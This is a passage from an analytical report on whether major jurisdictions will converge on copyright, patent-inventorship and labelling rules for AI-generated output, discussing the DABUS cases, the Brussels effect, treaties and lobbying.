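Kenya and Namibia are missing from all three lists, and their versions seem to come from South Africa rather than directly from Britain. Unlike the British Act, all three African statutes extend the clause to computer programs and put it in the past tense. South Africa also inserted a paragraph making the author of a program the person who "exercised control over the making" of it. Kenya has the same paragraph in the same place, but it mistakenly refers to the author of "a computer programmer" and to control over "the working of the program"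 instead of its making. These errors suggest that the drafter did not think the rule through for Kenya.

Only countries that had inherited British law, either from Britain or by way of South Africa, seem to have copied the clause. Familiarity with that law made copying easy, but AJ Park points out that Australia, which shares the inheritance, did not adopt the clause. The spread stopped in 2001, two decades before generative AI gave the clause a practical use.

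Courts have rarely considered the clause on authorship of computer-generated works. *Nova v. Mazooma*, a computer game case, is the one British judgment on it that lawyers regularly discuss. Irish judges have not yet considered who is the author of a work that no human created, according to *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (McLoughlin, Bourke and colleagues, 2026). The South African law firm Werksmans cites *Payen Components*, a case from the 1990s, and reads the clause as protecting AI-generated content only if a human directed the process. India's Registrar first applied the Indian version at length in August 2026, 32 years after Parliament passed it.

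Kenya is the oddest case. In 2025 its Copyright Tribunal heard a dispute over books that were partly AI-generated. According to CM Advocates' *The Copyright Tribunal Affirms the Human Authorship Requirement*, the tribunal said that the Copyright Act does not expressly address AI-generated works and that copyright requires human creative input, relying on a section that demands "sufficient effort". The firm's account does not mention the same Act's clause on computer-generated works. The tribunal decided the case on another ground, that the copyright board had exceeded its powers, so its remarks on AI carry limited weight. Still, a specialist tribunal passing over the clause fits what Berkowitz and colleagues would expect of law that a country copied without much thought.

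Hong Kong's government reviewed the clause and kept it. Its 2024 consultation drew 62 written submissions, and most respondents agreed that the law already protects AI-generated works. In *Enhancement of the Copyright Ordinance regarding Protection for Artificial Intelligence Technology Development* (2025), the government found no good reason to amend the clause, noted that Britain might repeal the original, and promised to follow the British review closely. A British repeal would show whether the countries that copied the clause would also drop it. Hong Kong's reasons for keeping it concern its own plans to become a centre for technology and for trade in intellectual property, which suggests that it would not follow Britain quickly.

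WIPO might have spread the rule more widely. Around 1990 its staff drafted model copyright provisions on "computer-produced works", and WIPO raised the subject as a possible addition to the Berne Convention, but governments did not take it up. The WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996, which came out of those talks, covers computer programs and creative databases but has no provision on works without a human author. The British clause was therefore never supported by a treaty, and after 38 years only Britain and India, among the five, have it.

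### DABUS and the human inventor

Alongside his copyright applications, Thaler began applying in 2018 for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light. He filed in more than a dozen jurisdictions and named DABUS as the inventor each time. Because the inventions and the claimed inventor were the same everywhere, the differences in outcome must come mainly from the laws and the judges.

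The American patent office treated Stephen Thaler's applications as incomplete because they named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor instead of a human. He lost in a district court and then on appeal, where the judges started from the ordinary meaning of the Patent Act, which calls an inventor an "individual" (Foley & Lardner, 2022). The US Supreme Court declined to hear his case on 24 April 2023 (Managing IP, *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision*). That December, Britain's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that only people can be inventors (Managing IP, *AI can’t invent, UK Supreme Court rules*). The European Patent Office, which is not an EU body but grants patents for all EU countries, had reached the same result in 2021. Its board of appeal upheld another refusal in February 2026.

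Unlike the other courts, an Australian judge accepted in July 2021 that an AI system could be an inventor, reasoning that nothing in Australia's Patents Act forbade it. Five appeal judges reversed the ruling in April 2022.

The Artificial Inventor Project, which runs Thaler's campaign, reports that patent offices in Canada, South Korea, China, New Zealand and Brazil have rejected his applications and that he is appealing. It lists the applications in India and Singapore as not yet examined. Canada's commissioner reasoned that an application must come from the inventor or the inventor's legal representative, and that a machine cannot have a legal representative. According to Mondaq, Canada's Federal Court was expected to rule in 2026.

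The project counts three successes, in South Africa, Germany and Switzerland, but only South Africa accepted a machine as inventor. Its patent office did so in July 2021 without examining whether the law allows it, because the office checks only the paperwork and leaves other questions to any later lawsuit. Germany's highest civil court held in 2024 that the inventor must be human, but accepted a form that named Thaler as inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to produce the invention. A Swiss court took a similar course in 2025. Thaler's side accepted this wording in Germany but would not accept a similar correction in India without conditions.

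Judges in these countries reached nearly the same result in about five years, with no new treaty and no pressure from a foreign government. The American law firm Brooks Kushman (2026) calls the American ruling a bright-line rule, but the law changed little. Patent statutes already assumed a human inventor who could own an invention and sign it over to an employer, and judges spelled out that assumption in Thaler's cases. In Holzinger's terms, the agreement was saturated before Thaler filed anything. One extra provision can make a difference, as copyright shows. The patent laws of Britain and India contain nothing like section 9(3) of Britain's copyright act, and on patents both countries agree with the United States.

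*Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi, 2026) finds that American, European and Indian law all require a natural person as inventor, and that updated guidelines let people who contribute to AI-assisted inventions claim patents. The open question in patent law is now how much a person must contribute. Whether examiners in different countries will draw the line in the same place is as uncertain as it is for prompts.

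### A rough base rate

| Case | First mover | Who followed | Main mechanism | Do four of the five share the rule? | Years to reach four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in software | United States, 1980 | India 1984; Japan and UK 1985; EU and China 1991 | Similar court rulings, American pressure, EU law, TRIPS | Yes, all five | 11 |
| Chip layouts | United States, 1984 | Japan 1985; EU 1986; UK 1987; India 2000; China 2001 | Reciprocity, then TRIPS | Yes, all five | 16 |
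| Database right | EU, 1996 | Three neighbours bound by treaty; a few others | EU law inside Europe; reciprocity outside it | No, only the EU and UK | Not in 30 |
| Computer-generated works | United Kingdom, 1988 | Seven jurisdictions, 1992 to 2001 | Copying among heirs of British law | No, only the UK and India | Not in 38 |
| Human inventor | None; older statutes assumed it | Courts confirmed it, 2021 to 2023 | Courts reading similar statutes | Yes; India's office has yet to decide | None needed |

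Three of the five cases ended in a rule that at least four jurisdictions share. For software and chips, American pressure or reciprocity started the spread of the rule and a trade treaty completed it. Four jurisdictions had the rule after 11 years for software and 16 for chips. In the patent cases, courts confirmed within about five years what their statutes already implied. For databases, reciprocity without a treaty failed to produce a shared rule. Seven places voluntarily copied the British clause, but only India is among the five jurisdictions compared here.

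The patent cases are of little use for forecasting questions on which the five jurisdictions now disagree, because the courts had no disagreement to resolve. That leaves four cases. The first rules written for generative AI date from 2023, so 2031 will be their eighth year. None of the four older rules had reached four jurisdictions by its eighth year. Software would be an exception if French and German law counted for the whole EU, since four jurisdictions would then have shared the rule by 1985, but that count is generous because the German test was strict. Four cases are too few to justify a forecast of zero. Laplace's rule, a standard correction, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which turns none in four into 17% and one in four into 33%. A probability in that range is a reasonable starting point for any question on which the five are divided, before considering what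 is peculiar to AI.

The range is rough. It rests on five well-known cases, and cases often become well known because a rule spread or because people complained when it didn't. There is no literature on national rules that no other country noticed, which probably makes spreading look more common than it is. The software and chip cases are also not fully independent, since the same treaty settled both. In every case with a first mover, it was the United States, the EU or Britain, so the list doesn't help in judging how far a Chinese or Indian rule might spread. The list also leaves out data protection law, the usual example of European influence abroad, which would raise the count of successes.

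## Can the EU, the US or China set the rule for everyone else?

Data protection law is the usual example of one jurisdiction setting rules for much of the world. The EU limits what companies may do with personal information, and many governments and companies far from Europe now apply similar limits. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this influence the Brussels effect. If it extended to AI output, the five jurisdictions could end up with the same rule without negotiating one.

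### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, argued that market forces alone can turn an EU rule into a global one. A foreign company has to follow EU rules to sell in the EU, and it may then find that following them everywhere is cheaper than running two systems. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she set out five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet to have this power:

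- **Market size:** it has a consumer market that few global companies can afford to leave.
- **Regulatory capacity:** its institutions can write detailed rules and enforce them.
- **Strict standards:** it has the political will to demand more than other governments do.
- **Targets that cannot leave:** it regulates something that cannot move abroad to escape the rule. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can move.
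- **Products that are hard to split:** law, technology or cost discourages companies from selling one version there and another elsewhere.

Bradford distinguishes the *de facto* Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide, from the *de jure* effect, in which other governments write EU-style rules into their own law. Governments sometimes do this because companies that already comply want their domestic competitors to bear the same costs. Bradford stresses that governments often do not adopt such rules, so a company may apply the EU rule for years while the law in its home country stays the same. The agreement index would not register the company's change, because it scores only law.

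The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that rival standards emerge when great powers disagree. Bradford replied that where her five conditions hold, the stricter regulator's standard prevails even then. The EU, the United States and China disagree about AI, so it matters which scholar is right.

### The spread of data protection law

Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973. By March 2025, 172 countries had one, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws*. An average of 3.3 countries a year adopted their first such law over the whole period, and 5.4 a year since 2020. A newer count for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions (Simpson, *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*). The EU, Britain, China and India all have a general data protection law, but the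 United States has only state laws and sector-specific federal laws.

These counts are weaker evidence of EU influence than they look. The EU adopted its current privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in 2016. IAPP's *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs* counted 120 countries with national privacy laws in 2017 and 137 in 2024. That is an increase of about 2.4 a year, which is slower than Greenleaf's long-run average. Whether the GDPR set off a surge therefore depends on which list one uses, and neither list shows where a country's rules came from.

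*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a Princeton student thesis which found that 58% of popular websites let American users both delete their data and take it elsewhere. The GDPR guarantees both rights, but no US federal law required websites to offer them. The paper also counts six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, that had adopted rules similar to the GDPR's within a few years. China borrowed selectively, with a 2021 law that gives people GDPR-like protection against companies but not against the state.

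Some scholars instead credit Convention 108, a data protection treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. The treaty predates and influenced the EU's first data protection directive, adopted in 1995. Britain passed its first data protection statute in 1984, so the EU did not cause it.

Besides market forces, EU law gave other countries a reason to copy the GDPR. It restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker protection, and Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, notes that other countries wanted to keep data flowing to and from the EU. Countries that copied the GDPR could hope for easier transfers in return, but copying the EU's test of originality would bring no comparable benefit. Most likely, the EU shaped the content of many data protection laws but was only one of several reasons why governments passed them.

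Data protection law also spread slowly. India became the fourth of the five jurisdictions to have a general law with its Act of 2023, 28 years after the EU's directive. Data protection, like software and chip layouts, was therefore an eventual success but not a quick one. Together with the four earlier cases in which governments started from different positions, it makes five cases, none of which had reached four jurisdictions by its eighth year. Laplace's rule then gives 14%, or 29% if software counts as an early success, compared with 17% and 33% when data protection is left out.

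### Labelling and authorship under the five conditions

The conditions apply very differently to a labelling duty, which attaches to a product, and an authorship rule, which decides who owns a right within one country's territory.

| Condition | EU labelling duty | EU authorship rule |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Yes: few large providers can ignore EU users | Irrelevant: companies can sell output that has no copyright |
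| Regulatory capacity | Yes: the Commission has issued guidelines and a code | Weak: the Court of Justice has not ruled on AI output |
| Strict standards | Partly: China demands more of platforms and private users | Unclear: refusing copyright limits the owner but frees everyone else |
| Targets that cannot leave | Yes: viewers stay in the EU | Irrelevant: moving abroad does not change who owns the right in the EU |
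| Products that are hard to split | Yes for hidden marks, no for visible notices | No: copyright is already separate in each country |

Whether labelling rules spread depends on the last condition. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, a company will sell its EU version elsewhere if the revenue from that version, minus the running cost of compliance, exceeds the revenue from a separate version, minus the cost of maintaining it. By this test, it is more profitable to use hidden marks everywhere, since customers do not see them, but to keep captions to the EU version, since they can put viewers off and are easy to remove.

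Specialists disagree on the same question about the AI Act as a whole. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises an argument by Christoph (2026) that the GDPR made companies rebuild their data systems, after which a weaker parallel system made no economic sense, whereas the AI Act lets a provider sell an identical model everywhere and give only its European customers the full paperwork. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the safety measures in the EU's code for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so customising them for each market would be expensive. Each argument fits part of the labelling rules, since visible notices resemble the paperwork Christoph describes and marking built into a generator resembles Iradukunda's safety measures.

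Liability for copied output can also extend to the model itself. The Munich court found that a model contains copies of song lyrics. Providers can switch a filter on or off by country, but they build the model once for all countries. If higher courts uphold the finding, a German rule could affect what users elsewhere receive, although a provider could also withdraw the service from Germany.

An authorship rule gives companies nothing to standardise, because the same file can have a different legal status in each country. The designer's unedited lighthouse picture can be free to copy in the United States and protected in China. At most, an authorship rule can change how companies work. The American rule on prompts is the strictest, so it gives them the most reason to record what their staff contribute. This is a kind of de facto Brussels effect, coming from Washington, but it changes habits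 in design studios without changing other countries' law. An authorship rule can spread only if a legislature or court chooses to copy it.

### The 2022 forecast for the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung based their forecast on the European Commission's 2021 proposal, before the EU agreed the Act. They expected both kinds of Brussels effect for parts of it. Companies would probably sell EU-compliant versions of some high-risk products, such as medical devices and software for managing workers, in other markets. They expected the duty to disclose AI-generated content to have only a "very weak" effect on companies, because a disclaimer is a superficial change that is easy to confine to Europe. They saw a modest chance that companies would show AI tags everywhere, since removing them might look dishonest. They could not say whether governments would copy the duty. Two months earlier, Alex Engler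 had made a more cautious forecast in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect*.

The forecast of a very weak effect looks right for visible notices. It did not cover hidden marks, because the EU did not add the duty to mark output in machine-readable form until after 2021. Large companies that serve several markets are already adopting those marks, so the effect on firms may be stronger than the forecast implied.

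Evidence about companies in general is thin. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026), a Euronews article, reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act in their governance disclosures. Of the companies that cited it, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU. That is roughly 96 companies, or 3% of the sample, and about a third of them were American. The article says these companies had no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the Act also covers foreign companies whose systems or output people use in the EU, so many of them may be obeying the law. The Foundation called the effect "not yet broad-based".

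*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies' privacy policies still use the GDPR's vocabulary but that the AI Act had left "only faint traces". Only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the Act. This is only weak evidence against the Act's influence, because privacy policies are an unlikely place to find labelling rules and the study predates the labelling duties.

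### Few governments have copied it

South Korea comes closest to following the EU. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the law sets transparency requirements and rules for high-risk systems, which also apply to companies abroad. A lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI* groups Korea and Brazil with the EU because all three scale duties to risk. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues instead that Korea borrowed the EU's language on risk and transparency but left out its pre-launch inspections and capped fines at 30 million won, about €21,000. The two readings are compatible if Korea took the EU's outline and wrote its own details, as most governments did with environmental rules.

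Brazil has been debating a bill with EU-style risk categories since 2023. The Senate approved it in late 2024, but it was still not law at the end of July 2026. Canada's comparable bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. Peru has two AI laws that echo the EU's, although CEPA doubts that it can enforce them. Norway is adopting the Act itself, whereas Switzerland has rejected that approach in favour of targeted changes to existing laws. Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *International AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). Both the EU and China had adopted labelling rules by then, so we can't tell from the date which of them, if either, its drafters used.

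The EU's delays probably made other governments less likely to copy the Act, but they do not explain the lack of copies. In 2025 the European Commission considered pausing the Act's implementation, under pressure from the Trump administration and European companies, and in 2026 the EU amended the Act. A government looking for a finished model would have found one that the EU was reconsidering. But Korea passed its lighter law in December 2024, before the debate about a pause. CEPA blames the Act's complexity and the cost of complying before launch, both of which predate the delays. The delays also hardly affected the labelling duties. Bradford correctly predicted in 2014 that the main limits on the EU's regulatory power would come from inside the EU.

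Among the five jurisdictions, the clearest sign of European influence is in California. The state legislature postponed its AI Transparency Act to the day the EU's labelling duties began, and two legislatures are unlikely to choose the same day by chance. But California had already written the rules themselves, so it followed the EU more on timing than on content. Britain follows the EU only in its test for originality, which it inherited from its EU membership, and there is no evidence that India took its labelling rules from the EU.

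Crum thinks the Brussels effect is the wrong model for AI. He prefers "experimentalist governance", a theory in which governments facing an uncertain problem watch one another and copy selected practices without a central rule-setter. California's adjustment fits this theory well. But the theory also allows for lasting differences wherever circumstances differ, so almost any result would fit it and it is harder to disprove than Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect.

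### American influence without strict rules

The United States has the market and the institutions to set rules for other countries but, according to Bradford, has lacked the will to write strict consumer rules since the early 1990s. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore thought a "Washington effect" unlikely. The US influences AI output mainly in other ways.

American companies' technical choices about SynthID watermarks and C2PA metadata affect users in Britain, India and the EU as well as at home. But both the EU and California require these companies to mark output, so their worldwide marking reflects American engineering and only partly American law. If a hidden mark becomes universal, nobody will be able to cleanly separate the influence of the engineering from that of the law.

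Foreign judges and officials use arguments from American courts as they see fit. India's Registrar used an American precedent to reach a different result from the American one. The Delhi High Court could still use the *Thaler* ruling to move closer to the American result.

Most of the 14 jurisdictions that Cullen International compared require a human author for copyright, but the dates do not support the idea that they took this rule from the United States. The Beijing Internet Court required a natural person in *Feilin* in April 2019, a month before Thaler applied for registration in the United States, and the EU's originality test is a decade older. If Britain repeals its clause on computer-generated works, that will be convergence without following the United States, unless ministers cite American law.

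Political pressure is the third route. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes a reverse influence in which American deregulation encourages Europe to slow down. Britain shows the most signs of sharing Washington's preference for light rules. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it joined the United States in declining to sign a statement on AI that China and every EU member supported. But Britain already favoured guidance for particular sectors over a general AI law, so Washington may have reinforced a choice Britain had made on its own.

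American influence of this kind cannot produce a common labelling rule. Even if it succeeds in Britain, the split will stay at three to two, with the EU, China and India requiring labels and the US and Britain not requiring them. Only trade pressure strong enough to make the EU, China and India repeal their rules would change that.

### Chinese rules and Chinese models

China has the best claim to have been first on labelling, because its 2023 rules required providers to identify AI-generated content before the EU adopted its Act. Siegmann and Anderljung noted in 2022 that China was already moving ahead on systems that generate content, which left the EU less room to influence it. A dominant jurisdiction must have the rule first, so the EU could not easily claim credit if all five jurisdictions ended up with labels.

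China lacks one of Bradford's conditions. Companies that operate both in China and abroad mostly sell separate versions, as ByteDance does with TikTok, so they have no reason to change what they offer elsewhere when China adopts a strict rule. Bradford doubted in 2021 that a Beijing effect would come soon. She argued that Chinese consumers did not yet spend enough per head to demand protective rules as Europeans do, and that China exported its standards mainly by building infrastructure abroad.

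Developers around the world download and run Chinese AI models, but this spreads Chinese technology much more readily than Chinese regulation. The platform checks, uploader declarations and prescribed wording in China's labelling system all depend on Chinese law, so they do not come with a downloaded model. A developer in Mumbai or Manchester who runs the model decides whether to add any mark. Chinese services sold abroad also have to follow local rules.

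The EU and China come closest to competing over metadata, and the evidence there so far favours Drezner. The EU's code and the Chinese standard still call for different records, and Bradford's prediction that the stricter regulator would prevail has not come true. However, nothing has forced a choice between the two, because one file can hold both records.

India is the only one of the five whose labelling rules resemble China's. Its IT ministry gave domestic reasons for them, including deepfakes, misinformation and threats to "national integrity", according to an explanatory document reported by LexisNexis (2026). This is only weak evidence against Chinese influence, because the two governments are rivals and the ministry would have little reason to admit copying Beijing. If India later adopted China's metadata fields or its Morse code signal for audio, that would be strong evidence of borrowing.

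## Do treaties, trade deals or business push countries towards one rule?

A company can embed the same hidden mark in every file it makes, but the law on who owns a picture changes only when a state changes it. States sometimes change such laws together because a treaty binds them, as when TRIPS required copyright protection for software, or because businesses ask them to. The United States, the United Kingdom, India, China and every EU member state belong to the Berne Convention, and TRIPS binds all five jurisdictions. The five still have no common rule on AI output, so neither treaty has settled its status.

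### Neither treaty defines an author

The Berne Convention sets minimum rights and requires national treatment, meaning that each member protects foreign works as it protects its own. This applies even if a work has no protection in its country of origin. TRIPS requires WTO members to follow nearly all of the convention's rules, but not the one on moral rights.

Article 1 of the Berne Convention sets up a union to protect the rights of authors, but the treaty doesn't define "author". In *Voices near and far*, van Eechoud observes that authorship and original work are central to copyright everywhere, but countries do not define them uniformly.

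The Australian copyright scholar Sam Ricketson argued in a 1992 lecture that the word "author" in the Berne Convention means a human being. Jane Ginsburg of Columbia University built on that lecture in *People Not Machines*. Other provisions of the treaty support this reading, since the term of protection runs from the author's death, moral rights protect the author's honour, and an author can qualify through nationality or residence. Judge Millett later read the American statute in much the same way. Several members weaken the argument by letting a company count as the author of what its staff create, but people still make the creative choices in those cases, and the law only moves the title to their employer.

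Even if Ricketson and Ginsburg are right, Britain and India are not breaking the Berne Convention, because Article 19 allows members to give more protection than the convention requires. If "author" did include the person who starts a machine, the United States and China would be in breach whenever they refused copyright to AI output. No government appears to have made that complaint, although Britain has had its clause since 1988. The convention is therefore compatible with both answers that the five jurisdictions now give.

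The Berne Convention would be very hard to amend. A revision needs a unanimous vote, more than 180 states are members, and the last full revision was in 1971.

### An American picture in a British court

Suppose a man in Boston types one short prompt, accepts the first image and publishes it on an American website. A British company prints the image on greetings cards without asking him, and he sues in London. He could not have stopped an American company from doing the same in the United States, because the image has no copyright there.

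British law covers works by residents of other Berne and WTO countries, and works first published there, so the image qualifies on both grounds. Section 9(3) would probably treat him as the author because he typed the prompt. The American refusal does not matter, since protection in Britain does not depend on protection in the country of origin.

The Berne Convention lets a country limit a foreign work's copyright term to the term in its country of origin. Britain does this for ordinary works, but the British Act exempts computer-generated works and protects them for fifty years from the end of the year in which they were made. A defendant therefore could not shorten the British term by arguing that the American term for this image is zero. If the image was made in December 2026, it has copyright in Britain until the end of 2076, unless it fails the British originality test.

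The treaty may not *oblige* Britain to protect the image. The duty of national treatment applies to works that the convention protects. On Ricketson and Ginsburg's reading, an image without a human author is not such a work, so Britain protects it by choice and could stop protecting American images of this kind while still protecting British ones. The counterargument is that Britain classes the image as an artistic work with an author, and a state that gives its own people copyright in artistic works cannot easily deny it to foreigners.

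Two features of the British Act suggest that Parliament did not see computer-generated works as ordinary Berne works. The Act gives them no moral rights, and it protects them for fifty years from creation, whereas the Berne Convention's fifty years start at publication even for an anonymous work. No court has decided whether they are ordinary Berne works. India would face the same question if the Registrar's order survives the appeal.

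If the British company had generated the image and an American had copied it, the company would have no claim in the United States. American law would treat the image as it treats American ones, which is all that national treatment requires. Americans can therefore sue over such images in Britain, but Britons cannot do so in the United States.

This gives a country with generous rules a reason to withdraw them, because its own businesses pay foreign owners and get nothing back. The reason seems weak in practice, because the UK Government did not mention it when it proposed repeal and hardly anyone brings such claims.

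### A related right would let a state demand reciprocity

Lawyers treat authors' rights and related rights as separate systems. For that reason, *The International Framework for the Protection of Authors* (Ricketson, 2018) leaves out the treaties on performers, record producers and broadcasters. Under TRIPS, states owe these three groups national treatment only for the rights listed in the agreement. States have even more freedom when they create a new kind of right, which is how the EU could reserve its database right for European makers.

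Britain could use the same freedom. It could repeal section 9(3), create a short new right in AI output, and grant it only to people from countries that offer something similar. The man in Boston would then lose his case unless Congress had passed a comparable law. Some respondents to the British consultation proposed part of this, a right like the one in sound recordings, and most of them suggested it last two to ten years.

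If the new right in AI output covered pictures and texts and stopped people from copying them, trading partners could call it copyright under another name and demand national treatment. Creators would also fight the new right at least as hard as scientists and librarians fought the American bills to create a right in databases.

Governments have not agreed on reciprocity even for broadcasters, whose related rights are already established. WIPO's copyright committee has discussed new protection for broadcasters at every session since 1998, according to WIPO's *Report on the Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR)* (2026). WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2026) lists the choice between national treatment and reciprocity among three areas that still need agreement before states can call a conference to adopt the broadcasting treaty. At that pace, a treaty on AI output first discussed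 in 2027 would still be a draft in the 2050s.

### WIPO is discussing AI without writing rules on output

WIPO's director general, Daren Tang, argued at a copyright forum in Dunhuang, China, in November 2026 that the human creator must remain at the centre of copyright (People's Daily Online, *Human creators must remain at center of copyright system*, 2026), but he cannot impose that view on member states.

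The states themselves have started with AI training. In December 2025, the copyright committee commissioned a study of how countries deal with it, and planned to discuss the study at a session ending on 4 December 2026. Its last two meetings also included information sessions on generative AI, where governments could describe what they were doing at home. The chair's summary from May 2026 mentions no draft text or study on who owns AI output. Latin American and Caribbean states want to go further and have asked for a study of legal approaches to AI and copyright, and for a permanent place on the agenda for digital copyright, according to the International Publishers Association.

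WIPO also held its first Global Forum on IP and AI in Geneva on 9 and 10 November. The programme included authorship, training and the protection of people's voices and faces. Participants generally agreed that AI challenges the concepts of author and inventor, according to Wang (2026), in *首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. That is far from agreement on replacements, which the forum could not have adopted anyway because, according to WIPO's *Global Forum on IP and AI* page, it has no norm-setting function and leaves such decisions to the standing committees.

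WIPO's technical work may matter more. Its AI Infrastructure Interchange, which started in 2026, brings experts together on metadata, watermarks and identifiers for works. It will not set policy or legal standards either, but *From AI Policy to AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that choices about metadata and identifiers can influence later policy. The article adds that this work was under way months before member states met to discuss WIPO's AI plans as a whole. If the work produces a common format, it will affect labelling rather than authorship. Companies already have reasons to use the same hidden marks for labelling.

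The WTO shows even less activity. Its summary of the TRIPS council's November meeting, *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026), does not list AI output among the main subjects.

### Trade agreements

Two of the five could settle the matter in a trade agreement without waiting for WIPO. It is unconfirmed whether any agreement among them from 2025 or 2026 contains a clause on AI output. The agreement that Britain and India signed in July 2025 is the first to check, because both countries give copyright to computer-generated works and could have promised each other to keep doing so.

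Indirect evidence suggests they did not. Eight months after the signing, the UK Government proposed to remove the British protection, and its chapter on the subject mentions no trade commitment that would prevent this. A softer clause, such as a promise to exchange information about AI and copyright, is still possible, but it would not change either country's law.

American pressure did most to spread copyright in software, so a clause on AI output would matter most if the United States wanted one. But it has little reason to want one, because asking other countries to protect AI output would mean asking for more than it gives at home, and asking them to require a human author would take rights away from Americans like the man in Boston. American negotiators have much more at stake in rules that cost American AI companies money, such as labelling duties and liability for output.

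### AI companies can do without ownership

Companies that sell generative AI do not depend on copyright in its output. OpenAI earns money by selling access to its models, and it told the British government that repeal would not affect it. A few respondents to the consultation argued instead that customers might find AI less attractive if they could not protect the results, but OpenAI apparently did not expect to lose much business that way.

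The UK Government found little evidence that anyone uses the protection or that it affects creativity and innovation. It also doubted that the original reason for it still holds. Copyright encourages people to make things that are expensive to create and cheap to copy, but AI output is cheap to create too. It added that the United States and China attract more AI investment than Britain without this protection. That comparison is weak evidence at best, because both countries have much larger economies and many other attractions for investors.

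Users of AI want certainty more than uniformity. Of those who answered the question, 87% thought the British law on computer-generated works needed to be clearer. Either repeal or a better definition would make it clearer, even if no other country did the same.

### The software industry may come to want a rule

One weakness of this evidence is its age. The British consultation closed in February 2025, and AI has since taken over much of the work of writing code. *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) collected the following figures in October. In early 2025 Microsoft's chief executive said AI had written 20 to 30% of the code in its repositories. Google reported in 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman put his company's share at about 80%. One estimate is that AI writes around half of all new code across the industry.

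Guadamuz argues that if AI output has no copyright, the software industry, one of the world's most profitable, is moving into the public domain. Software companies rely on copyright for their licences, and investors rely on it when they value, fund or buy those companies. He suggests that either a great deal of software has no protection, the law has to adapt, or existing law already has the tools to deal with the problem. He also stresses that the popular belief that AI works have no copyright comes largely from American cases.

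The third possibility is at least partly right. The percentages measure who wrote the lines, which doesn't settle who made the creative choices. A developer who designs a program's structure, divides the work among AI agents and rewrites what they return may well be the author of an AI-assisted work, even in the United States. Older code also keeps its copyright. But under the US Copyright Office's rule on prompts, a developer who describes what a feature should do and accepts the first version that works would have little claim to copyright, though they might have a stronger one in China.

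Companies also have other ways to protect code and other output.

| Substitute for copyright | What it can stop | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Customers who copy or resell output against terms they accepted | Strangers, who accepted no terms |
| Trade secrets | Employees and partners who take unpublished code | Published output; rivals who work out the method lawfully |
| Technical controls | Access to code on a company's own servers | Pictures and songs, which anyone can capture once they are public |

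Contracts can restrict copying where copyright does not. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that database law did not prevent Ryanair from using its website's terms to restrict the copying of flight data, even if neither copyright nor the database right protected the data. TRIPS also already obliges every WTO member to protect trade secrets, meaning valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. All five jurisdictions therefore share a basic duty to protect this substitute for copyright, and their disagreement about copyright may make little difference to a company that runs its program on its own servers.

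Technical controls are weaker than they look, because the American law against breaking digital locks covers only copyrighted works. If a program had no copyright, a rival could break its lock without violating that law.

Two groups cannot easily use these substitutes. Open-source developers publish their code and rely on copyright to enforce their licences. People who sell pictures, music or games have to show their output to the public. Sellers of recordings and films can use related rights in Britain and the EU, but sellers of still images cannot. These groups have the most to gain from a common rule that protects AI output, but so far neither appears to have organised a campaign for one.

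### Creators are pushing in the other direction

The best-organised demand comes from the creative industries, which want less protection for AI output. Writers, musicians and artists told the British government that machine-made works compete with theirs and could flood the market. Many of the 3,465 people who gave written views on possible reforms wanted creators to share the rights or income from computer-generated works, especially where the AI had trained on their work. Creators also want suing to be easier. Asked whether the current rules on liability for output let owners enforce their copyright, 41% of online respondents answered no and 3% yes; the rest did not answer. The most common campaign reply favoured holding both developers and users liable, but developers first.

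Creators usually direct these demands at their own governments, but the demands can still make national laws more alike because creators in different countries want much the same thing. If British creators get section 9(3) repealed, Britain will join the United States and China in requiring a human author, even though nobody set out to harmonise the laws. That would be another example of what Holzinger and Knill call independent problem-solving.

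When creators and publishers do ask for international rules, they mostly ask for other things. Participants at a Beijing publishing forum in June 2026 called for international cooperation on copyright frameworks that would support fair compensation and make sources traceable, according to Digital Watch's *Beijing publishing forum calls for AI copyright standards*. The UK Government similarly proposes to work with other countries on common solutions for labelling, but its plans for computer-generated works involve only British law.

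Demand for one rule on who owns AI output is weak because the companies with the most money do not need it, the people who would benefit are scattered, and the strongest lobby wants AI output to have no copyright at all. Demand for common technical marks is stronger because the same companies have to comply in several markets. Software is the most likely source of change. If a court refused copyright in a valuable commercial program because AI had written it, the industry would have a reason to lobby in every large market, as American software companies did over Japan's bill in the 1980s.

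## How likely is each outcome by 2028 and by 2031?

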